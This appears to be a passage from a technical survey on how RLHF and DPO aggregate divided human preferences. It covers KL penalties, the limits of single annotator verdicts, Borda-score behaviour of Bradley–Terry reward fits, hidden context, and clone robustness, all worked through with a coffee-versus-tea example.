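Quality scores often favour a small β. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports how often an automatic judge preferred summaries from DPO-trained models to human-written ones at different values of β. As β rose from 0.025 to 0.7, the KL divergence from the reference policy fell from 97 to 3.8. The win rate peaked at 71.5% at β = 0.07 and was only 57.8% at β = 0.7. A developer who looked only at win rates would choose the smaller of these two values, but win rates don't measure whether the model still gives a range of answers.

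The best trade-off also varies by task, and a strong penalty can preserve variety only if the reference policy has it. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares KL penalties from 0.001 to 0.3 on tasks with several correct solutions. On one task, PantryPlan, a β of 0.3 kept diversity at 0.93, close to the starting model's 0.91, and 83% of problems had at least one correct answer in eight attempts. On a mathematical task, MathIR, the same β gave a diversity of only 0.10 and a success rate of 21%. A method that replays earlier correct solutions reached 82% on MathIR, but its diversity was even lower, at 0.04.

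According to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), some recent methods drop the KL penalty to let the policy move further from its starting point, while other researchers find that a well-designed penalty improves both reasoning and stability. The methods that drop it are for tasks with checkable answers, where the aim is usually to move all probability to correct answers. Using them with a reward fitted to divided preferences would bring back the pure maximization problem, limited only by when training stops.

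#### When the actual penalty differs from the setting

Setting β above zero does not guarantee the intended penalty. Training software has to estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comedy of Estimators* that several common ways of doing this push the policy in the wrong direction on average. The simplest estimate is the logarithm of the ratio between the new and reference probabilities of a sampled response. Subtracting it from the reward works as intended. But if the software adds it to the loss and differentiates it directly, the average gradient is exactly zero because the probabilities of all possible responses always add up to one, so the penalty has no systematic effect at any value of β. In the paper's experiments, this setup also made training unstable at some settings.

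Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) usually puts a different estimate in the loss, which also fails to give the correct reverse KL gradient. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have been using something closer to forward KL by accident. *Doubly Robust Alignment* reports that TRL, a popular training library, used a default β of 0.04 for GRPO in 2025. If rewards are on a log-odds scale and the reference model favors neither answer, that β would give 99.996% coffee under reverse KL and 95.3% under forward KL. The choice of estimate could therefore determine whether users ever see the minority answer.

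Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the latest version of the model, which can also weaken the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that, if each round reaches its optimum, the policy after i rounds is the same as after a single round at β/i. Each round multiplies coffee's odds by 1.5^(1/β). Starting from an even reference with β = 1, the first round gives 60% coffee, the second 69.2%, and the tenth 98.3%.

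## Whether a split label shows disagreement between people or noise within one person

Suppose a developer puts the drink prompt to 1,000 people, once each, and 600 choose the coffee answer. At least two populations could produce this result. In a divided population, 60% of people always choose coffee and 40% always choose tea. In a wavering population, everyone has the same tastes and chooses coffee 60% of the time. A model that always suggests coffee never gives the tea drinkers in the divided population what they want, but it gives everyone in the wavering population the answer they choose most often. The fitted reward gap is 0.405 in both cases, so RLHF would train the same policy for both.

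### Why one verdict per person is not enough

In either population, a randomly drawn person chooses coffee with probability 0.6. If each person answers once, any particular sequence of n verdicts with k for coffee has the same probability in both populations, 0.6^k × 0.4^(n−k). Asking more people gives a more precise estimate of the 60% but no information about which population they belong to. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) conclude in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that any statistical test using only such data will be wrong at least half the time for one of the two populations, which is no better than tossing a coin.

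Comparing more responses doesn't help distinguish disagreement from noise when each person gives only one verdict. If every member of a population were replaced by someone who, before each question, adopts the opinions of a randomly chosen original member, the new population would have no lasting disagreement, but single verdicts from it would have exactly the same probabilities as before.

This also limits what a developer can learn from a poor fit to the Bradley–Terry model. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that a mixture of people who each follow the model need not follow it as a group. Suppose 50% of people rank coffee above tea above water, 10% rank coffee above water above tea, and 40% rank tea above water above coffee. Coffee beats tea 60–40 and tea beats water 90–10, so the model predicts that coffee beats water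 93% of the time, but it does so only 60% of the time. This mismatch rules out a population of identical people who each follow the Bradley–Terry model. It doesn't rule out identical people who each pick one of the three rankings at random, in the same proportions, every time they choose.

Some people may have no preference at all and choose only because the interface makes them. To include this possibility, Saravanan and colleagues score a coffee verdict as +1 and a tea verdict as −1 and describe each population by three numbers. The average score is μ, which is 0.2 for a 60–40 split. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance between people in their own long-run average scores. The last number, α, is the share of responses that would be a tie, a refusal or an abstention if the interface allowed it. Assuming that people without a preference choose at random, single verdicts determine μ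 and leave the other two free to take any non-negative values that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

A 60–40 split is therefore compatible with any τ from 0 to 0.96, and with up to 80% of the responses being forced choices.

### Data that can separate the populations

The simplest way to tell the two populations apart is to ask each person the same question twice. Members of the divided population always repeat their answer, while members of the wavering population change theirs 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time.

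Most populations are somewhere in between. Someone who chooses coffee with probability p gives two conflicting answers with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaging this over the population gives the rate at which people disagree with themselves, D_same. Two different people disagree at a rate D_diff, which depends only on the average of p. Subtracting one from the other leaves twice the variance of p, or in the notation above,

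D_diff − D_same = τ/2.

The table shows four populations that a developer could not tell apart from single verdicts.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | No preference | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose coffee, 40% always tea | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0.96 |
| 62.5% choose coffee nine times in ten, 37.5% one time in ten | 48% | 18% | 0% | 0.60 |
| 20% always choose coffee, 80% have no preference | 48% | 40% | 80% | 0.16 |
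| Everyone chooses coffee six times in ten | 48% | 48% | 0% | 0 |

The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know their tastes. People who remember their earlier answer and repeat it will seem more settled than they are, so researchers usually wait before asking again or reverse the order of the responses. If the wait is long, however, the formula can count a real change of mind as noise.

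Asking people the same question repeatedly doesn't show how many have no preference, but giving them a "no preference" option does. Saravanan and colleagues tested what each kind of data adds in a simulation where the right action was to average out the noise, personalize the answer, or ask for more information, depending on the population. Single verdicts alone identified the right action little better than chance. Adding repeated questions identified the prompts that called for personalization, adding an option to abstain identified those that called for more information, and only both together reliably identified all three kinds. They built the simulated data to match their theorems, so the results illustrate the mathematics and are not evidence about real annotators.

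The amount of data needed is a practical obstacle. The simulation used 512 single verdicts per prompt and up to 64 of each richer kind. For the same settings, the paper's formula guarantees the right action on one prompt with 95% confidence only after about 36,000 single verdicts and 9,000 repeated pairs. The guarantee is conservative, so fewer may be enough, but most real responses appear in just one comparison. Averaging the two disagreement rates over many prompts would need much less data per prompt. It would show how much of the disagreement in a dataset is persistent, though not which prompts it affects.

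#### Linking different questions

Developers can also learn about persistent tastes without repeating a question, if they know which answers came from the same person. If people who choose coffee over tea also tend to choose espresso over green tea, their answers are not independent noise. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea precise with a model in which each person values a response by a weighted sum of its numerical features, using their own weights. One comparison per person is enough to find the population's average weights but not how widely the weights vary. Two comparisons per person determine the whole distribution.

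This result also holds when people answer with Bradley–Terry noise. It assumes that researchers can find pairs of responses that differ in any combination of features they choose, and that tastes are weighted sums of those features. Ge and colleagues note that preference datasets typically don't keep annotator identities, so researchers can't apply the method to them afterwards. According to Halpern and colleagues, asking people to pick the best of three responses can reveal similar information under suitable assumptions.

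Anonymous labels can also hide which answer is better for people on average. Suppose 80% of people have a reward gap of 1.10 in favour of coffee, so they choose it three times in four, and 20% have a gap of 7 in favour of tea, so they almost never choose coffee. The total is again 60–40 for coffee, but the average gap is 0.52 in favour of tea, whereas in the wavering population it is 0.405 in favour of coffee. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn from anonymous labels which response has the higher average reward. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem because their model links each person's answers across questions and gives everyone weights of the same overall size, so no minority can have much stronger preferences than everyone else.

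Shirali and colleagues also show how to use pairs of verdicts from the same person. They take the probability that someone chooses coffee both times and subtract the square of the overall coffee share. This gives 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24 for the divided population and 0.36 − 0.36 = 0 for the wavering one. This difference is the variance of p, and dividing it by the squared slope of the logistic function gives the approximate variance in rewards. They use this to correct the DPO loss for differences between people.

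### Two readings in the theory of choice

Both explanations of a split label are older than language models. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person's impression of an option varies between occasions around a stable average, and that the person chooses whichever option makes the better impression at the time. He first applied this to one observer's repeated judgements, and treated a group of observers who each judge once as a separate case with an extra assumption.

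R. Duncan Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) is also about a single person's choices. Luce assumed that a person's odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. It follows that each option has a strength for that person, who chooses it with probability proportional to that strength, as in the Plackett–Luce model. Shirali and colleagues point out that standard preference learning uses a single reward function to apply this theory of individuals to a whole population.

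Economists developed the other reading. In the 1970s, Daniel McFadden divided an option's utility into a part that the researcher can predict and a part that the researcher cannot observe. Even if everyone chose with complete certainty, their choices would still look random to the researcher. If the unobserved parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the difference between two of them follows the logistic curve, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

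The random part of the formula may therefore change every time a person answers, or it may be fixed for each person and vary only between people. More recent work often combines the two. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives each person a separate utility function and adds Bradley–Terry noise to that person's choices. The population in the table where people choose their favourite drink nine times in ten also combines differences between people with noise in each person's answers.

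### What the ideal output would be

Labels can split for reasons other than taste and noise. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists ambiguous items, uncertain annotators, genuine disagreement and questions with several correct answers. How a model should handle a split depends on its cause.

If people have lasting differences in taste, a model that always gives the same answer fails the same people each time. It could instead mention both drinks, ask the user which they prefer, or adapt to what it knows about the user. A later section discusses the separate question of whether it should also suggest coffee to 60% of users.

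If people waver because they hardly care, they lose little when the model always suggests coffee. But some people vary their choices because they like variety, and a mixture would be better for them. If the variation comes from careless clicking, the model should give the answer people would choose if they paid attention.

Splits caused by factual errors need different treatment from splits in taste. Suppose the question is "What is 17 × 24?", and 80% of labelers prefer the answer 408 while 20% prefer 398. The model should answer 408 every time, as it would under pure reward maximization. If it reproduced the split, it would be wrong 20% of the time. Majority voting distorts a split in tastes, but it helps here. If each labeler is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and the majority of five 94.2%. But if most labelers share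 a misconception, both maximization and voting will entrench it, and only a check against the facts will help.

Asking people twice would not expose this kind of error. Someone who believes the answer is 398 will probably choose it again, just as someone with a stable preference would repeat their choice. So Saravanan and colleagues do not claim that all persistent disagreement should be preserved.

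Ambiguous prompts can also produce labels that are consistent within each person but conflict between people. One prompt in the HelpSteer2 dataset was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a type of database). One response described itself as a server, while the other displayed a command prompt and asked what to do next. Both responses reflect reasonable readings of the prompt, so the ideal output might be a short clarifying question or an answer that covers both readings.

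The labelers' instructions can be ambiguous too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each could still answer the same way every time. The remedy would be clearer instructions, since the two may disagree only about the meaning of the word.

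### How much annotators disagree, and about what

Agreement rates show how large the problem could be. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data and 77.3% among a separate group who produced none. They also cite 73% agreement among researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summarization, so expertise in the task evidently doesn't remove disagreement.

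Agreement in the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined is lower than the raw percentages might suggest. Their version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. In *TaP* (2025), by contrast, people judged 300 pairs of responses, with ties allowed, and agreed nearly 80% of the time. Language models that labeled the same pairs agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. Developers who replace human labelers with several models may therefore see much less disagreement than exists among people.

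To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read samples of contested pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. Some of the most common were:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

A split on one pair could have several causes. The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotator error. The figures show that plain mistakes cannot explain most of the splits, but that errors and unclear prompts are too common to ignore. A policy that reproduced every split in these datasets would also reproduce some cases where labelers missed an error.

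But the categories describe how the responses differ, and the researchers had to infer the annotators' reasons. Three of the researchers independently classified 50 pairs from each dataset, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.59 and 0.58. More importantly, a difference in length can split the labels even if no annotator has a lasting preference about length. The same person might choose the detailed answer in the morning and the short one when tired. Ruling this out would require the same annotators to judge the same pairs more than once.

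*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers more direct evidence of lasting differences between annotators. It separates the variation in human labels by source: the items, the annotators and the relations between annotators. In its case study, stable tendencies of individual annotators mattered more than random noise, and certain pairs of annotators consistently agreed or disagreed. The case study covers one labelling task, and the balance could be different for chatbot responses.

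### What happens when people answer twice

Political scientists faced this problem long before AI developers did. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same survey questions at different times. On several political issues, the correlation was so low that many respondents seemed to have answered without having a stable opinion.

A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes close to the RLHF setting. Participants compared two responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, one of which used personal information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%. Ignoring ties, we would expect this rate if each person chose their usual favourite 80% of the time. If such people all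 had the same favourite, their labels could still split 80–20.

Participants repeated 73.9% of the 46 choices they had first described as much better and 58.6% of the 29 they had called slightly better. We would expect people to repeat stronger preferences more often, but with so few comparisons the difference could easily be due to chance. The overall rate of 68% is also lower than the agreement between different labelers in the InstructGPT project. Under the formula above, this would be impossible if both figures described the same people and pairs. But they come from different tasks, and this study counted a choice that became a tie as inconsistent, so we cannot subtract one figure from the other.

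Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgements in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses out of 100, they found 683 cases in which the same annotator had rated nearly identical material twice. In about 20% of these cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

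The researchers then examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the material was identical. They judged that 57% showed no real preference, as with the greeting, and that 32% showed a preference formed on the spot, as when one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The researchers selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so the percentages don't apply to ratings in general.

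The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. Its figure of 36% inconsistent ratings is too high as a measure of noise because it includes prompts that differ in meaning. On pairs with the same meaning but different wording, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One rater gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm rating of 100 and gave a reworded version 0.

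Less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, so their noise did not simply average out. Removing them changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the rating difference may arise because anyone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

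Annotators' own ratings are more stable on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some of the pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. They were highly consistent with themselves but only moderately consistent with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.373 for overall similarity. A divided population would produce this pattern, although these annotators were judging similarity rather than stating preferences.

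Disagreement between people and noise within one person are both large enough to matter, and their proportions seem to depend on the task. To measure both in a preference dataset, researchers would need several people to each label the same pairs more than once.

### Whether reward models can tell the difference

Ordinary reward models do not reliably detect that a pair is contested, let alone why. Zhang and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a Bradley–Terry model much larger than the ones they trained themselves. On pairs where annotators agreed, it gave the response it scored higher an average win probability of 84%. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the average was still 76%.

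Zhang and colleagues separated contested from agreed pairs better with reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. The improvement was 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But these models learned to predict disagreement between labels, whatever its cause. If careless clicking splits the labels on a certain kind of prompt, a model that predicts the split is working correctly.

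*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also replaces the single score with a distribution, here over a fixed set of ratings. The chance that coffee wins is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from tea's. The paper suggests that a wide distribution can indicate uncertainty and that one with several peaks can capture disagreement among annotators.

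However, comparisons often do not determine the shape of the distribution. Suppose tea always gets a rating of 5. Coffee wins 60% of the time if its rating is 9 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, which looks like a sharp division of opinion. It also wins 60% of the time if the ratings are 6 and 4 with the same probabilities, which looks like mild uncertainty. Comparisons with other drinks could narrow down the shape, but they would not show whether ratings vary between people or within each person. The paper's benchmark results, which improve on earlier reward models by 2.9% to 7.4%, measure how often the model picks the right winner, so they do not test this.

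A reward model could predict fairly well from the text why a label split. It might learn that labels on arithmetic tend to split because of mistakes and labels on poetry because of taste. To learn this, it would need examples where someone had established the cause by repeating questions, checking facts or interviewing annotators.

Information about how people reached their verdicts might also help. Halpern and colleagues note that the time someone takes to choose can indicate how strong their preference is. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read each pair and found more disagreement among those who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice. The paper interprets this as indecision, which would point to noise within a person. But an annotator might also go back and forth because the prompt is ambiguous or both answers contain errors.

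## What a single reward keeps when groups rank answers differently

With two responses, the one that most people prefer gets the higher reward, but with three or more it may not, even if the developer knows everyone's preferences exactly.

Suppose 60% of people rank coffee above tea above water, and the other 40% rank tea above water above coffee. Everyone answers consistently, and the developer has unlimited comparisons of every pair. Coffee is the majority's first choice and beats both other drinks 60–40. But a Bradley–Terry fit gives tea the highest reward, so a policy that only maximizes reward suggests tea every time.

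### Why rewards follow the Borda score

The Borda score of a response is the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. It takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the corresponding voting rule in the 18th century. If the alternative is equally likely to be either of the other two drinks, the scores are:

- coffee: (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6
- tea: (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7
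- water: (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2

Tea scores well because everyone prefers it to water. Coffee loses points because 40% of people put it last.

A Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses in exactly this order. The theorem assumes that the reward model can give each response any reward, that comparisons are unlimited, and that finite rewards minimize the logistic loss. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Write q(y,z) for the share of people who prefer y to z, and draw z at random from the responses that labelers compare, counting a comparison of y with itself as a tie. Raising r(y) changes the average loss at a rate proportional to the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − q(y,z). At the minimum this rate is zero, so

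E[q(y,z)] = E[σ(r(y) − r(z))],

where both averages are over z. The left side is the Borda score of y. The right side increases with r(y) and is the same function for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. (Counting self-comparisons as ties moves all the scores towards one half, but doesn't change their order if every response is equally common.)

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, Lester Ford did so in 1957, and later authors restated it. All of them assumed the Bradley–Terry model was true. In 2009, Anderson and colleagues stated the link with Borda voting in roughly the form above, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied it to RLHF.

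Solving the equation for the three drinks, with water's reward set to 0, gives about 1.24 for coffee and 1.55 for tea. The fitted model gets each drink's average win rate right and every individual comparison wrong:

| Comparison | People who prefer the first drink | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee or tea | 60% | 42% |
| Coffee or water | 60% | 78% |
| Tea or water | 100% | 82% |

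A KL penalty does not correct the order. If the reference policy suggests the three drinks equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 suggests tea 95% of the time and coffee less than 5%. So the majority's answer wins when there are two responses, but it can lose when there are more.

A single reward could have ranked the drinks in the majority's order. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that some reward agrees with every majority verdict unless the verdicts form a cycle. There is no cycle here, since coffee beats tea and both beat water, but the logistic loss selects a different reward. Merging the labels by majority vote before fitting would put coffee first. According to Halpern and colleagues, merging replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests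 they win.

#### What the Borda rule favours

The Borda rule tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some people love and others reject. Halpern and colleagues note the usual criticism, that it rewards bland answers. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three groups of readers of equal size. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have a higher average reward than medium ones, but medium summaries have the highest Borda score, at 50.3% against 49.8%. Purely maximizing a reward that follows the Borda ranking would produce medium summaries every time, even though their lead is only half a point.

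Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda voting also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Coffee drinkers in the example could claim to prefer water to tea. If slightly more than a third of them did so, tea's score would fall below 0.6 and coffee would get the highest reward.

The theorem describes an ideal fit, but a real reward model scores all responses with the same parameters, so changing one reward changes others. If everyone prefers one response to another, an unrestricted fit always gives the preferred one the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. The best overall fit may rank a pair against everyone's preference in order to match many other comparisons. The proof constructs a case where this happens, so it doesn't show how common such cases are in practice.

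### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity and mood, the day of the week, and the instructions the annotator received. The fitted reward averages over all of these according to the Borda rule.

The main example is an assistant for college applicants. Most users come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. For a minority, the same information could decide whether they can afford college. If the labels don't record income, the fitted reward is higher for answers that leave out the grants, even though including them would benefit users more on average.

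Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit still ranks responses by average utility if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, under a mild condition on that distribution. The coffee example violates the same-distribution assumption because opinions vary more about coffee, which everyone ranks first or last, than about tea, which nobody ranks last.

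The researchers also tested a case in which the hidden context was known, using Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where some comparisons are labelled for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 52.4% of these prompts, the harmlessness model on 3.7%, and the combined model on 25.1%. But the harmlessness model was no better than guessing at recognizing helpful answers to ordinary prompts, so discarding the helpfulness labels would not be a solution.

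To detect hidden context, they trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. They then calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the response itself accounts for. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. A second version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The combined data had the lowest r² both times, but a single r² is hard to interpret without a comparison, because 0.53 was the result for the combined data in the first version and for the harmlessness data alone in the second.

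With the second version, scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution lowered the jailbreak rate to 13.4%. This scoring rule penalizes responses on which the two sets of labels conflict, which works well when conflict is a sign of danger. For coffee and tea, it would penalize whichever drink divided people more.

### Why the reward depends on which responses labelers saw

A Borda score is an average over alternatives, so it depends on which alternatives labelers see and how often. Let a, b and c be the shares of coffee, tea and water among the responses in the comparisons. Coffee's Borda score minus tea's is then

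0.1a + 0.1b − 0.4c,

which is positive only if c is below 0.2. Coffee therefore gets the highest reward if fewer than a fifth of the responses suggest water, and tea does if more than a fifth do. Water is nobody's first choice, but its frequency decides between the other two.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a more general result: if the best Bradley–Terry fit mispredicts any comparison, some other way of sampling the same responses changes the reward gap for that pair or another pair. The fit above, for example, predicts that coffee beats tea 42% of the time, when the true rate is 60%. If labelers saw tea more often, the 60% would count for more in coffee's true average win rate, while the 42% would count for more in the average predicted by the old rewards. The two averages would no longer match, so the rewards would have to change. If the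 Bradley–Terry model were exactly true, the same rewards would fit however often each response appeared.

More data does not help, because the theorem already assumes unlimited comparisons. The effect also lets the reference policy influence the result through the reward as well as the KL penalty, because developers often sample the responses for labelling from that policy or a similar model.

Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to estimate how much the sampling of answer options could affect their ranking. They estimated each political group's rewards for the options, then calculated Borda rankings under different sampling distributions. The ranking could change on 306 questions (20%), and the top option could change on 136 (9%). In half of the cases where the ranking changed, moving less than 23% of the probability from some options to others was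 enough to change it from the ranking under uniform sampling.

In one survey question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Of the four possible answers, the one expressing the second-lowest likelihood had the highest Borda score under uniform sampling, although no group ranked it first. Moving 20% of the sampling probability changed which answer scored highest. The options were survey answers rather than chatbot responses, and the comparisons were simulated, so the percentages may differ for real preference data. The example does show that the effect can occur without an artificial set of preferences.

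#### Near-duplicates

Language models often produce many wordings of the same answer, which can easily change the sampling shares by accident. Suppose labelers compare four coffee answers, four tea answers and one water answer. Water's share is 11%, and the coffee answers get the highest reward. Adding two rewordings of the water answer raises its share to 27%, and the tea answers then get the highest reward, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

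In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a reward-fitting method robust to added copies if a sufficiently close copy of an existing response gets nearly the same reward as the original, and adding it hardly changes any other reward. They prove that the standard fit, with a small penalty on large rewards to guarantee a solution, lacks this property.

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others. They represent responses as points in a space and weight each one by the fraction of the space that is closer to it than to any other response. In a unit square with responses at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the response at (1, 1) is added at (0.9, 1), the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395. Together they have 0.42, only a little more than the original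 had alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove that a fit weighted this way is robust as long as people's preferences change smoothly across the space.

They also tested both methods on descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator. In the original data, the standard fit gave romance the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-duplicates, art came first. The weighted fit gave roughly the same rewards both times.

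Procaccia and colleagues designed this case to show the problem, and they draw no conclusion about how common it is. Halpern and colleagues point out that the method depends on how one measures similarity between texts. The method also makes the ranking stable but doesn't favour the majority's answer. If it gave all three drinks equal weight, tea would still have the highest reward.

### How the spread of preferences changes the reward gap

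Even with only two responses, the fitted reward gap generally differs from the average of people's own gaps. Let Δ_u be person u's reward gap, Δ̄ the average gap and Var(Δ_u) the variance between people. Shirali and colleagues use the approximation

share choosing coffee ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) Var(Δ_u),

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. The first term is the share that would choose coffee if everyone had the average gap. The variance term is the correction for disagreement, and it has the opposite sign to Δ̄, so it pulls the share back towards 50% and sometimes past it.

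Suppose half the population has a gap of 0 and the other half has a gap of 2 in favour of coffee. If everyone had the average gap of 1, 73.1% would choose coffee. The actual share is the average of 50% and 88.1%, or 69.0%, and the approximation gives 68.6%. A Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled labels therefore gives a gap of 0.80 instead of 1. DPO has the same problem because it fits the same pooled shares.

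The approximation is rougher when some people feel very strongly. In the earlier population, where most people mildly preferred coffee and a minority strongly preferred tea, the average gap alone would imply a coffee share of 37%. The variance term raises the estimate to 68%, which overshoots the actual share of 60%.

### What the impossibility results assume

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward must differ from the reward of a sufficiently distinctive group. If φ* contains the parameters of the pooled reward and φ_u those of group u, then

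‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η_u)/(4D).

Here η_u is the group's share of the labels, and D is an upper limit on the size of the feature vectors that represent responses. With two groups, ε measures how different their preferences are. With more than two, the bound is informative only for a group that differs from some comparison group more than all the other groups do. The bound includes a factor of 0.9 for a 10% minority and 0.4 for a 60% majority, so smaller groups can expect larger errors.

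A second theorem turns this into a lower bound on how much worse the shared policy is for the group than a policy trained on the group's own reward. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. But part of the shortfall would remain with any shared policy, however many rewards the developer fits, because no single policy can be ideal for both coffee drinkers and tea drinkers if their ideal policies differ.

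Their experiment on movie reviews is better evidence of an avoidable failure. Most of the simulated annotators wanted positive reviews and hardly cared about length, while a minority wanted short reviews and hardly cared about sentiment. A short, positive review would have satisfied both groups. RLHF with one reward produced positive reviews but did not satisfy the minority's preference for short ones.

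Liu and colleagues give a different reason why a single reward can fail. Suppose one person ranks coffee above tea above water, a second ranks tea above water above coffee, and a third ranks water above coffee above tea. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer coffee to tea, two prefer tea to water, and two prefer water to coffee. This is a Condorcet cycle. No reward can match all three majorities, because it would have to score coffee both above and below water. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the three drinks equal rewards and predicts an even split on each pair.

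Liu and colleagues consider three or more labelers who each rank n responses at random, choosing at each step with probability proportional to a response's strength. As n grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast. Bradley–Terry requires that there be no cycles and also that the exact win rates fit its formula, so it fails at least as often as cycles occur.

With three labelers and three equally strong responses, the chance of a cycle is one in eighteen. The chance becomes large when a few labelers rank many responses, because a single cycle anywhere in the set counts. Rankings generated this way would satisfy Bradley–Terry exactly across an unlimited population, so for a fixed set of responses with different strengths, the cycles disappear as more people vote. The result shows that small panels ranking many responses will rarely agree with any single reward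 on every pair, but not that large populations have cyclic preferences or that cycles usually affect the best responses.

### Fitting and maximizing cause separate losses

Fitting one score per response loses information about who prefers what, and training a model to maximize that score makes it stop giving the answers the minority prefers. Completely solving either problem would not solve the other.

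Suppose a developer solves the maximization problem by giving each response the probability that the Plackett–Luce model assigns it under the fitted reward. With the three drinks, the policy would suggest tea 51% of the time, coffee 38% and water 11%. The policy still gives all three answers, but the fitted reward makes their shares wrong. Coffee is the first choice of 60% of people, and water is nobody's first choice.

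Even if the reward is perfect, pure maximization turns the 60–40 split between coffee and tea into coffee every time. A developer who knew everyone's individual rewards could calculate the true average reward of each response, but the policy that maximizes this average would still give a single answer unless there was a tie.

Improving the fit can make the outcome worse for the minority. With the original reward, the policy always suggests tea, which is the first choice of 40% of people and the second choice of everyone else. A reward that matched the majority's ranking would make the policy always suggest coffee, which is the last choice of that 40%. A later section applies another option, a lottery between drinks, to this example.

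### Separate rewards for groups and individuals

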